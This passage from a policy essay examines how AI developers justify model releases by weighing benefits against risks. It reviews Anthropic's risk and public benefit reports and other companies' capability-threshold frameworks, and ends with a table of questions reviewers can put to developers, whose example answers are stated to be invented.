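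The increase of one hundredth is invented, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's probabilities are too low. The calculation also leaves out every other risk, but it turns a vague dispute into one people can investigate. If the models' benefits are worth far more than $2 billion a year, Anthropic could show that, and readers could focus on the other risks. If they are worth less, the determination depends on which estimate of the danger is right.

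### Doubts about the company's objectivity

Mowshowitz is unsure whether the benefits section belongs in a risk report, and says Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its own work passes the test. He sees merit in several of its claims and thinks much depends on how people expect the company to behave in future. He welcomes the report overall because it reveals embarrassing failures that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

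His doubt about objectivity is justified, but it applies to the risk ratings too. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its risks are low, and any outsiders who accept its ratings do so because it publishes evidence they can examine. METR could examine the evidence for low risk and judge it inadequate, but a list of good deeds gives a reviewer much less to test.

Leaving the section out would only make Anthropic's view harder to challenge. It would be better for the trust to ask a relevant expert to review the determination. Mowshowitz notes that, as of the August report, the trust had not used its power to request outside review, and he recommends that it do so next time.

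### Other developers

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. These frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, so benefits matter mainly when a company sets its thresholds.

According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. A developer can use a capability threshold to justify such a delay without estimating what users lose by waiting or how many security flaws defenders could have repaired with the model in the meantime.

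The competitor clause in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework could help the company show that a release does little harm, but not that the release has benefits.

Meta's 2025 framework weighed benefits only for models below its "critical" threshold. Applying the threshold before weighing benefits was reasonable, but the threshold was weak because a model reached it only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. A model that made an existing route to catastrophe much easier could stay below the threshold, and its benefits would then count in its favour.

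The Chinese developer Moonshot has a rule against extending the frontier of cyber capability. The rule concerns only danger, but following it also gives up some benefits. Removing cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably made the model less useful both to attackers and to people who defend computer systems. Reporting both effects would help other developers decide whether to remove such data too.

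### Publishing benefits in a separate report

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In October 2026 it published a Public Benefit Report, separate from its Risk Reports.

Much of what the February Risk Report lists would fit well in a separate report. Discounts for non-profits and advice to lawmakers are things a company does for the public, and they are worth describing whatever the latest model can do. Moving them would also spare safety staff from having to promote their employer.

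But a report on the good the company does cannot replace the risk-benefit determination, which has to weigh the benefits of particular models against their harms. The easiest solution would be for the Risk Report to take specific figures from the benefit report, such as an estimate of how many flaws maintainers fixed with a model's help, and compare them with that model's risks over the same period, so that readers wouldn't need the rest of the benefit report.

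### Questions for reviewers

A reviewer can ask the questions below about any document in which a developer claims that benefits justify risks. The example answers are about the flaw-finding model and use invented details.

| Question | An uninformative answer | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does this support, and when did you make it? | "Our continued development of AI" | "Early access for maintainers, which we approved last week and will begin in March" |
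| What else could you have done? | "We could have stopped building AI" | "General release, or withholding the model. We give estimates for both" |
| Does the benefit come from this model? | "We advise governments on security" | "It finds serious flaws that our previous model missed" |
| What would people have had without it? | "Attackers would have the advantage" | "Maintainers would have repaired two-thirds of these flaws with existing tools" |
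| What changed for people outside the company? | "2,000 maintainers use it every week" | "We expect about 35 fewer serious break-ins a year" |
| Who bears a risk without benefiting? | "Society gains overall" | "Users of abandoned software, so we are writing repairs for it" |
| Have you counted any safeguard twice? | "Our strong access controls are a major benefit" | "The controls affect only our estimate of misuse" |
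| What finding would change your decision? | "We monitor the situation closely" | "We would end access if repairs prevented fewer than three break-ins a year" |
| Who checked the benefits? | "Senior management" | "An outside economist who saw our data and gains nothing from the release" |
| Did the benefits you forecast last time arrive? | "We have had a significant impact" | "We forecast 35 fewer break-ins, and the trial suggests 20" |

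A reviewer with time for only one question should ask what finding would change the developer's decision. To answer, the developer has to name an alternative it would switch to and estimate the benefit at least roughly. If it can't name such a finding, it probably decided on other grounds, and the reviewer should ask what they were.
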